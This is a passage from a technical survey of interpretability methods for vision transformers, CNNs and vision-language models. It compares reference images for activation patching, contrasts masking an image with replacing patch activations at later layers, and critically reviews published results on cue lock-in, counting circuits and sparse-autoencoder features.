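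Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since people who studied the model in detail probably found most of the parts that matter. I am cautious about this because the constants are fitted to the task and can encode whatever all the examples have in common. If every sentence calls for a name, a constant can push the model towards names, so the circuit needs fewer connections.

Image classifiers would have the same problem. If a researcher uses only photographs of zebras, the least harmful constant for a zebra-detecting head is its value on zebras, so ablating the head will appear to do nothing, as with the bird channel averaged over bird photographs. Including photographs of other classes helps, and so does taking each replacement value from a version of the photograph without the zebra.

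### Replacement activations from an altered photograph

Replacement activations taken from an altered photograph are values that the network really produced, but they also carry the effects of the edit into the ablation. The random-pixel row in Pochinkov and colleagues' results is an extreme case. Activations from an image of pure noise did about 9 points more damage than zeros, even though they came from a real forward run.

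Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, chose their reference images with this in mind. Their method, Vi-CD, searches for circuits in vision transformers. For each photograph x they use a reference image x̃ in which software has outlined the object and an inpainting model has filled the gap with plausible background. They then run both images through the network and mix the results. Each component v receives

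input to v = Σ over earlier components u of [i × r_u(x) + (1 − i) × r_u(x̃)]

where r_u is what component u adds to the tokens, and i is 1 if the connection from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The search starts with every connection in the circuit and goes through them one at a time. If switching a connection to its value on the reference image barely changes the logit of the class, the search removes it for good.

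Using 128 photographs per class, Żukowska and colleagues found circuits in a ViT-B that kept fewer than 10% of the connections and still recognized the class almost perfectly. The best of the faster methods they compared, which estimate each connection's effect from gradients, needed roughly ten times as many connections to reach similar accuracy.

The choice of reference strongly affects what these circuits can contain. The background is the same in the original and reference images, so a connection that carries only background information has the same value in both, and the search removes it. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for objects, not their surroundings. But for the classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow, the circuit for "wolf" could be nearly empty and still give the right answer, because a reference image that replaces the wolf with more snow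 still contains the evidence. If the references were photographs of cars, the connections that carry the snow would have to stay in the circuit.

The claim that a class needs less than a tenth of the connections therefore holds relative to a reference with the same background. Using such a reference is a partial ablation in Li and Janson's terms. Żukowska and colleagues tested no other kind of reference for their object circuits, so it's unknown how much the circuits would grow with a different one.

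The circuits also vary with the photographs used to find them. Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. The overlap between two circuits, measured as Jain and colleagues did for LIME maps, was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. They attribute the differences to redundancy, because several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job. That is plausible, and it is the same problem as with the beak and the wing. But overlap rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, so part of the variation came from having too few examples.

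### Noise, averages and inpainting compared

Two easier ways to make a reference are to add random noise to the tokens of the object's patches and to replace those tokens with average ones. Both are closely related to masking the image when applied at the input of a vision transformer, though they seem to be activation methods.

This is easiest to see for averages. Write W for the learned matrix that converts a patch's pixels x into a token, and p for the position embedding. Averaging the tokens for one position over many photographs gives

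average of (Wx + p) = W × (average of x) + p

which is exactly the token of the average patch. Averaged over thousands of varied photographs, a patch is close to a flat colour. Replacing a bird's tokens with average embeddings therefore amounts to painting the bird over with the dataset's average colour, outline and all. The equation holds only at the input. In later layers, the average of many tokens generally isn't the token of any image.

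Adding noise to the tokens is similar. In ViT-B/16, a patch has 768 pixel values and its token has 768 numbers, so if W has an inverse, any noise added to the token corresponds to some noise added to the pixels. The resulting pixel values might be ones that no image file could hold. Some information about the bird may also survive the noise.

Li and Janson tested how the replacement value affects claims about components in language models. They used prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", which GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, completes correctly. A common procedure adds strong Gaussian noise to the tokens of "Eiffel Tower", restores the original activations of a few layers, and measures how much of the correct answer's lost probability comes back. Layers that bring back a lot are supposed to be where the model retrieves the fact. Li and Janson repeated this procedure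 with an optimal constant instead of noise.

The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the loss with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Importance therefore looked more concentrated in a few layers with the constant than with noise. The constant's results are probably more accurate because it removes the subject completely and disrupts the later layers less, although nobody knows which layers matter most in GPT-2 XL.

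Applied to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the options compare as follows:

| Reference | What the replacement activations still contain | What they may add |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the bird's tokens | The branch, and possibly traces of the bird | Patterns that no photograph produces |
| Average embeddings for the bird's tokens | The branch, and the bird's outline | A flat patch of colour |
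| Inpainted background | The branch | Traces of the inpainting model, or a new bird |
| A photograph of a car | Nothing specific to this photograph | Evidence for a car |

Inpainting looks the most natural, but it can restore the object it was meant to remove, as LaMa did with the rose hips. The reference run then still contains evidence of the bird, and the components that detect birds look unimportant because their activations hardly differ between the original and reference runs. Flat colours and noise tend to make components look more important than they are.

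### How a black square can make a head look important

An invented classifier shows how a mask can create a false finding. It has three attention heads that contribute to the bird logit. The beak head adds 4 when it detects a beak, and the branch head adds 2 when it detects a branch. The grid head subtracts 3 when it detects a dark rectangle, a feature it learned from crosswords. In a photograph of a bird on a branch, the heads contribute 4, 2 and 0, so the logit is 6.

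A researcher now replaces each head's activation with its value on a reference image and records how far the logit falls:

| Head | Reference: black square over the bird | Reference: bird inpainted away | Reference: photograph of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak head | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Branch head | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Grid head | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With the black square, the grid head seems almost as important for recognizing the bird as the beak head, although it contributes nothing to the original prediction. Its activation on the reference image encodes the presence of a black rectangle, and copying that activation into the run on the intact photograph lowers the bird logit.

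Running the experiment in the other direction would seem to confirm the mistake. On the masked image the logit is 0 + 2 − 3 = −1. If the researcher restores the grid head's activation from the intact photograph, the logit rises to 2, and the head appears to carry evidence for the bird. But the logit rises only because the restoration removes the head's −3 response to the rectangle. Since noising and denoising agree, the usual check that a component is both necessary and sufficient does not catch this error, which is the missingness bias of masked images attributed to a particular head.

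The researcher could catch the error by putting an identical black square on an empty part of the intact photograph. Both images then contain a black square, so the grid head outputs −3 in each run and swapping its activation changes nothing. The drawback is that the "intact" photograph is no longer ordinary either.

Researchers can also reverse the roles of the two images, if the question allows it. Żukowska and colleagues did this for typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph makes a classifier output the word instead of the object. They studied the image with the writing and took the replacement activations from the original photograph, which is an ordinary picture. Every difference between the two runs comes from the writing, which is what they wanted to explain.

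To test the resulting circuits, they took the direction that distinguishes pictures with writing from those without and removed it from the activations along the circuit's connections. For large text, this cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections reduced the attack's success much less.

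A similar control in another of their experiments shows how much a random intervention can achieve. They used weapon circuits to stop a model from matching harmless photographs with captions altered to include words for dangerous objects. The model made this mistake for 11.68% of the photographs without any intervention, 5.15% when they intervened on the assault-rifle circuit and 9.09% when they intervened on random connections. About two-fifths of the improvement therefore came from disturbing any set of connections of that size, and without the random control it would have counted as evidence for the circuit.

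When several references are available, components that look important with all of them are the safest findings. In the invented classifier, only the beak head does. But a component that looks important with only some references isn't necessarily an artefact. The branch head looks important only when the reference is a car, because that is the only reference that removes the branch, and the classifier does use the branch.

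## Whether replacing a patch's activations removes the image region

Suppose we have two photographs of a branch that are identical except that only the first has a bird on it. We can remove the bird from the input by running the model on the second photograph. Or we can run the model on the first and, at some layer, overwrite the tokens of the bird's patches with their values from the second. Even with this perfect replacement, the results can differ, because other tokens may already hold information about the bird by that layer.

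Call the original photograph x and the one without the region x′. At layer l, let h_R be the activations at the region's positions, h_rest the activations everywhere else, including the class token, and g the layers that remain. The two methods compute:

masking the image: g(h_R(x′), h_rest(x′))

replacing the region's tokens at layer l: g(h_R(x′), h_rest(x))

Masking the image and replacing the patch activations differ only in h_rest, the activations of the other tokens. Before the first attention layer, the rest of the picture is the same in both photographs, so the two methods agree exactly. After it, any other token may have taken in information from the bird's patches, and replacement leaves that information in place. If the classifier uses only the class token, replacing patch tokens after the last layer has no effect. In such a transformer, the effect of replacement always starts at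 the full effect of masking and ends at zero, but how soon it falls varies between models and images.

Information spreads more slowly through ResNet-50's small filters, but the spread adds up over 50 layers. In the last feature map, the cells over the branch also respond to the bird.

### Removing a cue one layer at a time

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured this drop in a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, using two datasets that encourage a classifier to learn a shortcut. Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, and 95% of the training birds are on the background that matches their type. UrbanCars combines city and country cars with a background and an extra object, each of which matches the car type 95% of the time.

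Wang and Lu call the background or the extra object the "cue". Because the makers assembled these images from separate layers, it's possible to change the cue and leave the rest alone. For a duck on a lake, the reference image is the same duck, in the same place, on a land photograph. The region under test in Waterbirds is therefore most of the picture. They kept only pairs where removing the cue lowered the logit of the predicted class by at least 0.5, then proceeded as follows:

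1. Run the classifier on both images and store the activations at 13 points in the transformer or 17 in ResNet-50.
2. At one of these points, copy the activations at the cue's positions from the reference run into the original run. A position belongs to the cue if the cue covers at least a quarter of it. The class token always keeps its original value.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the logit.
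4. Go back to the two untouched runs and do the same at the next point.

Their withdrawability score compares the effect of this replacement with the effect of changing the image:

W_l = (z(x) − z_l) / (z(x) − z(x′))

Here z(x) is the logit on the original image, z(x′) the logit on the reference image, and z_l the logit after replacement at layer l. A score of 1 means the replacement changes the logit as much as removing the cue from the image does, and 0 means it leaves the logit unchanged.

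The locality score measures how much of the difference between the two runs is still at the cue's positions:

L_l = (sum of ‖h_l(x) − h_l(x′)‖ over the cue's positions) / (the same sum over all positions)

Take an invented image whose logit is 9 with the cue and 5 without it. The scores at two layers might be:

| Layer | Logit after replacement | Withdrawability | Difference at the cue's positions | Difference elsewhere | Locality |
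|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.4 | (9 − 5.4) / (9 − 5) = 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 8.6 | (9 − 8.6) / (9 − 5) = 0.1 | 3 | 9 | 0.25 |

The classifier gains 4 points from the cue in both rows. A researcher who tested only layer 10 would find a drop of 0.4 and could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the cue. Locality can also be low while withdrawability is high, if the cue's information spreads to other tokens but the later layers still depend on the original positions.

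Wang and Lu say that "lock-in" has occurred when withdrawability is 0.2 or less at three successive points. They give its depth on a scale from 0, the first point, to 1, the last:

| Dataset | Model | Pairs with lock-in | Median depth of lock-in (middle half of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 0.57 (0.50 to 0.65) |
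| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 0.62 (0.54 to 0.71) |

In the transformer, a depth of 0.57 is around the seventh of 12 layers. One layer is a step of 0.083, so the transformer's two medians are less than one layer apart. In 80% to 89% of the pairs where both events occurred, depending on the dataset and model, locality had fallen to half its starting value before lock-in.

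### What the appendix supports

Some of the numbers in the table follow from the design. In the transformer, the class token keeps its original value and the logit depends only on that token, so withdrawability must reach 0 at the last point for every image. Lock-in is therefore almost inevitable somewhere in the transformer, and only the depth at which it occurs is informative.

Lock-in is not guaranteed in ResNet-50, which computes its logits from the average of all 49 cells in the last map. If withdrawability is still 0.2 at that map, the few cells that lie mostly over the bird must account for 80% of the background's effect on the logit. That is possible, since those cells also respond to the surroundings, but 80% is a large share for so few cells.

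In the appendix's control experiments, swapping a lake for another lake doesn't produce the same pattern, and neither does replacing a random region of equal size. Replacing cells next to the cue has an intermediate effect. The random-region control can't cover most Waterbirds images, because their backgrounds fill more than half of the picture and leave no separate region of the same size.

Wang and Lu also built the reference images a second way, by drawing the new background at random from all backgrounds. Over 2,312 pairs, the rank correlation between the lock-in depths from the two methods was 0.79. The median difference in depth was 0.11, more than one transformer layer, so the depth for a single image is approximate.

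Widening the replaced area by one, two or four rings of cells delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. The paper takes this as evidence that the cue's information has spread beyond its immediate neighbours. The four-ring result is hard to understand for ResNet-50, whose last map is only 7 cells wide. Adding four rings to a background that surrounds a bird would normally cover the whole map, so every cell would have its reference value and withdrawability would be exactly 1. The paper describes a cap that leaves a tenth of the cells unreplaced, but only for a different kind of widening.

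Other figures are also difficult to reconcile with the definitions:

- In 6.3% of pairs, lock-in had already happened by the first usable point. Replacement there is nearly the same as editing the image, so the score should be close to 1.
- Suppose a bird fills a fifth of a photograph. For locality to fall by half, each of its tokens would have to change about four times as much as a background token, although only the background's pixels changed.
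- One measure compares a corrected prediction with the prediction on the cue-free image, and 0 means that they are identical. Removing the cue from the Waterbirds images should score 0 by definition, but the score listed is 0.36. A different replacement background at test time might explain it.

Nobody appears to have replicated this recent preprint yet. The general claim that replacing a patch's activations at a late layer removes less than masking the image is safe to accept, because it follows from how transformers work. The exact depths it reports need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

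### Correcting the classifier from inside

The preprint also compares the accuracy of input removal and internal replacement on the same models and cues. Wang and Lu trained a small network to reconstruct the cue-free activations from the surrounding ones, so no reference image is needed at test time, and a second network to choose the layer. On Waterbirds, averaged over the two models, the original classifier was right on 75.8% of its worst group, such as waterbirds on land. Removing the background from the image raised this to 85.7%, and replacing the background's activations at a chosen layer instead raised it to 93.8%. On birds whose background matched their type, accuracy was 93.0% with input removal and 97.2% with internal replacement.

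They conclude that removing a cue from the input isn't equivalent to resetting its influence inside the network, and suggest that input removal discards context the model needs. That may be right, but the reset network's advantage may come partly from the correct class labels, which it was trained on along with cue-free activations. The input edit involved no training.

They also report that in 83% to 91% of pairs, the best layer for a reset came before lock-in. The best layer before lock-in beat the best later one by 6 to 9 points of worst-group accuracy. These results may not independently confirm that lock-in marks a real boundary, because the reset network trained on each image only at a layer before lock-in. It had less training at late layers and may do worse there for that reason alone.

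### A transformer that counts squares

Huang and Chang (2025) show where the information goes with a simpler experiment in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. Each square fills exactly one patch and each rectangle fills three, so no mask cuts through an object. The model counted up to ten objects with 100% accuracy.

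Take an image with a square, A, and a rectangle, B, and a second image with only A. The model answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so removing B from the picture changes the answer. Huang and Chang then copied activations between the two runs, one layer at a time and in both directions:

| Activations copied | Layers where the answer changed to match the source image |
|---|---|
| B's patches | Early |
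| A's patches | Middle |
| Class token | Last |

Replacing B's tokens with those of the empty patches removes B from the count only when done in the early layers. In later layers, the model still answers 2 even though nothing at B's position indicates an object. Wang and Lu measured the same decline in the effect of replacement, but here the replacement is clearly valid because an empty patch is an ordinary input for this model.

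The result for A is more surprising. A's pixels are the same in both images, so swapping them in the input would change nothing. But copying A's middle-layer tokens from the two-object image makes the model answer 2 for an image with one object, so those tokens must contain information about B. Replacing a patch's activations in the middle layers can therefore remove too little, because the patch's information has moved to other tokens, and too much, because the patch's tokens now contain information from elsewhere in the image.

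A patch's tokens receive only vague information about the rest of the image. In a further test, the source image contained a rectangle and three squares, and the target image contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens from the source to the target at the seventh to ninth layers raised the model's answer from 1 to 2, but never to 4, the number of shapes in the source. Copying them from the tenth layer on had no effect.

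Huang and Chang also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token. By the middle layers, a probe could predict the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token there didn't change the answer, probably because later layers kept adding information from the patches. In the last layers, probes could also predict the count from the objects' own tokens, although replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer.

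They checked 20 pairs of images and found the same pattern, but they studied only one model and one artificial task. Counting also requires a model to combine information from the whole picture. A classifier that recognizes a bird by its beak needs to do this less, so the evidence might stay in the beak's patches through more layers.

### Features whose causes lie elsewhere

Two studies of models trained on photographs suggest that this mixing isn't limited to counting. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studies CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each token as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers usually name a feature after the patches where it is most active, so one that is most active on faces becomes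 the "human face" feature.

Han and colleagues found features whose activation on one patch depends on other parts of the image. One feature, which they called "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the evidence behind it was a frowning face together with spilled pills. They found this by tracing the feature's activation back through the network to the input patches, using an attribution method designed for transformers. Someone who ablated the floor token and saw the "despair" score fall would have wrongly reported that the floor mattered.

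In an insertion test of the tracing on a blank image, inserting the patches that the tracing ranked highest restored the feature's activation faster than inserting the patches where the feature was most active.

Han and colleagues then looked through the first 100 features at each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches didn't match their causes. Before layer 9 they found only a few, all active on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% at layer 22 of 24. In this small, subjectively judged sample, most features were still active where their causes were, even near the end of the network, so patch positions keep much of their meaning. But a feature that is active in the right place can also have copies elsewhere, so this doesn't show that ablating those patches would remove the information.

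*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a related mismatch in a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. The researchers scored each patch by how strongly its features matched the class token, and the highest-scoring patches were mostly in the background. Masking up to 70% of the patches in the input image, starting with the highest-scoring, didn't hurt accuracy and sometimes improved it. Masking the same share starting with the lowest-scoring reduced accuracy by up to 60%.

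The activation scores thus pointed to the background, while masking the input showed that the object mattered. The researchers infer that information about the object had moved into background tokens during training, which would be related to the behaviour that led Darcet and colleagues to add registers. The masking result doesn't prove this by itself, but it does show that a high score can't be taken as a sign that the pixels under that patch matter.

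### One position or all of them

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred tokens, which a language model processes together with the tokens of the question. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed such models pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour the object was. They wanted to know why the models sometimes answered "yellow".

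For nine models, they took 100 pictures each and copied activations from the run on the ordinary yellow banana into the run on the blue one. They did this at a middle layer, near the point where the answer "blue" first overtakes "yellow". The share of answers that switched from the visible colour to the usual one was:

| Positions replaced | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0% to 1% |
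| All text tokens | 0% to 2% |
| All image tokens | 51% to 84% |
| All tokens | 60% to 84% |

Researchers studying language models typically replace only the last token, because the model predicts its next word from that position. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the method fails here because visual information is spread over many image tokens. Their experiment shows only that the colour information was still in the image tokens as a group. It doesn't show how widely the information had spread among them, because the only single position they tested was a text token, and they didn't replace one image patch or only the banana's patches.

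We also learn little from the bottom row about the layer they chose. If we replace every token at any layer, the remaining layers receive exactly what they would have received from the picture of the yellow banana, so the first word of the answer must be the same as for that picture. The rate stays below 100% because the models sometimes answered "yellow" before the replacement, or gave a third answer.

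Comparing the last two rows model by model is more informative, because it shows how much of the colour's influence had already left the image positions. Replacing the image tokens alone had at least 97% of the effect of replacing everything in seven of the nine models, but only 70% in Qwen2-VL and 81% in InternVL2. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to differences in architecture that disappear in larger models. But the visible colour also overtook the usual one latest in these two models, at 71% and 66% of the depth, so the replacement probably came later too. By then, more of the information may have moved into the text tokens, as it moves into the class token of a classifier.

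*What's in the Image?* (2024) blocked attention instead of replacing activations, and found that image information can reach the answer through the question's tokens. When the answer's tokens couldn't attend to the image tokens, the model still described the picture with an F1 score of 0.4, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers stopped the question's tokens from attending to the image, the descriptions failed completely.

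There is also evidence that replacing activations can remove information about an image region. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) replaced the image tokens over an object with an average token, and the model became much worse at naming the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for both naming and locating objects in three models, with randomly chosen tokens as a control. Both conclude that the essential information lies within the object's outline.

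The tokens in these studies had already passed through an image encoder, where attention could have spread the object's information across the whole image, but most of it evidently stayed in the object's own tokens. Both groups intervened before the language model had processed the tokens, so their results don't show whether the information was still there halfway through the language model.

### When replacing a patch at a late layer changes nothing

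A null result from replacing a patch's activations at a late layer shows that the model doesn't need the image-specific information at those positions from that layer on. An engineer could therefore replace those tokens' activations with averages at that depth, and someone tracing a mechanism can conclude that the computation has moved elsewhere.

A small drop after replacing a patch's activations doesn't show that the model ignored the region. In the invented example, the drop of 0.4 at layer 10 could mean that the region never mattered, or that the model had already used it in earlier layers. Redundancy between neighbouring patches can also produce a null result. *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) reports that deleting one image token from a vision-language model's input barely changed its output probabilities, and the researchers then replaced nine at a time.

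Some explanation methods mask patches at the final layer, where the absence of an effect is the weakest evidence that the image region didn't matter. *DD-CAM* (2026) describes a search for the smallest set of patches that preserves a prediction. For vision transformers, it masks patch tokens at the input to the final layer and always keeps the class token. In ViT-Base, the class token has already gathered information through 11 layers by that point. If it holds enough evidence to identify a bird in the image, the search could discard the bird's own patches and still count the remaining set as sufficient. That set would be sufficient for the final layer, given what the class token already contains, which is a much weaker claim than most readers would take from a highlighted map.

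A positive result at a late layer is stronger evidence. It shows that later layers still use the tokens at that position, but the counting experiment shows that the information in them may have come from another part of the image.

If replacing a patch's activations at a later layer doesn't change the output, one can test why by removing the region from the image or, equivalently, replacing its tokens before the first attention layer. If the output still doesn't change, the model didn't need the region, though it may have relied on redundant evidence elsewhere in the image. If the output does change, the region's information had already moved to other tokens by the later layer.

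The second is to replace all the other tokens at the late layer, including the class token, and leave the region's tokens unchanged. In the invented example, this would lower the logit by 3.6 if the effects add, because 3.6 of the cue's 4 points had moved to other tokens.

Blocking attention from the region can then show which route the information took. However, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that this test measures how much the model's performance drops when a path is blocked, not whether the model normally uses that path.
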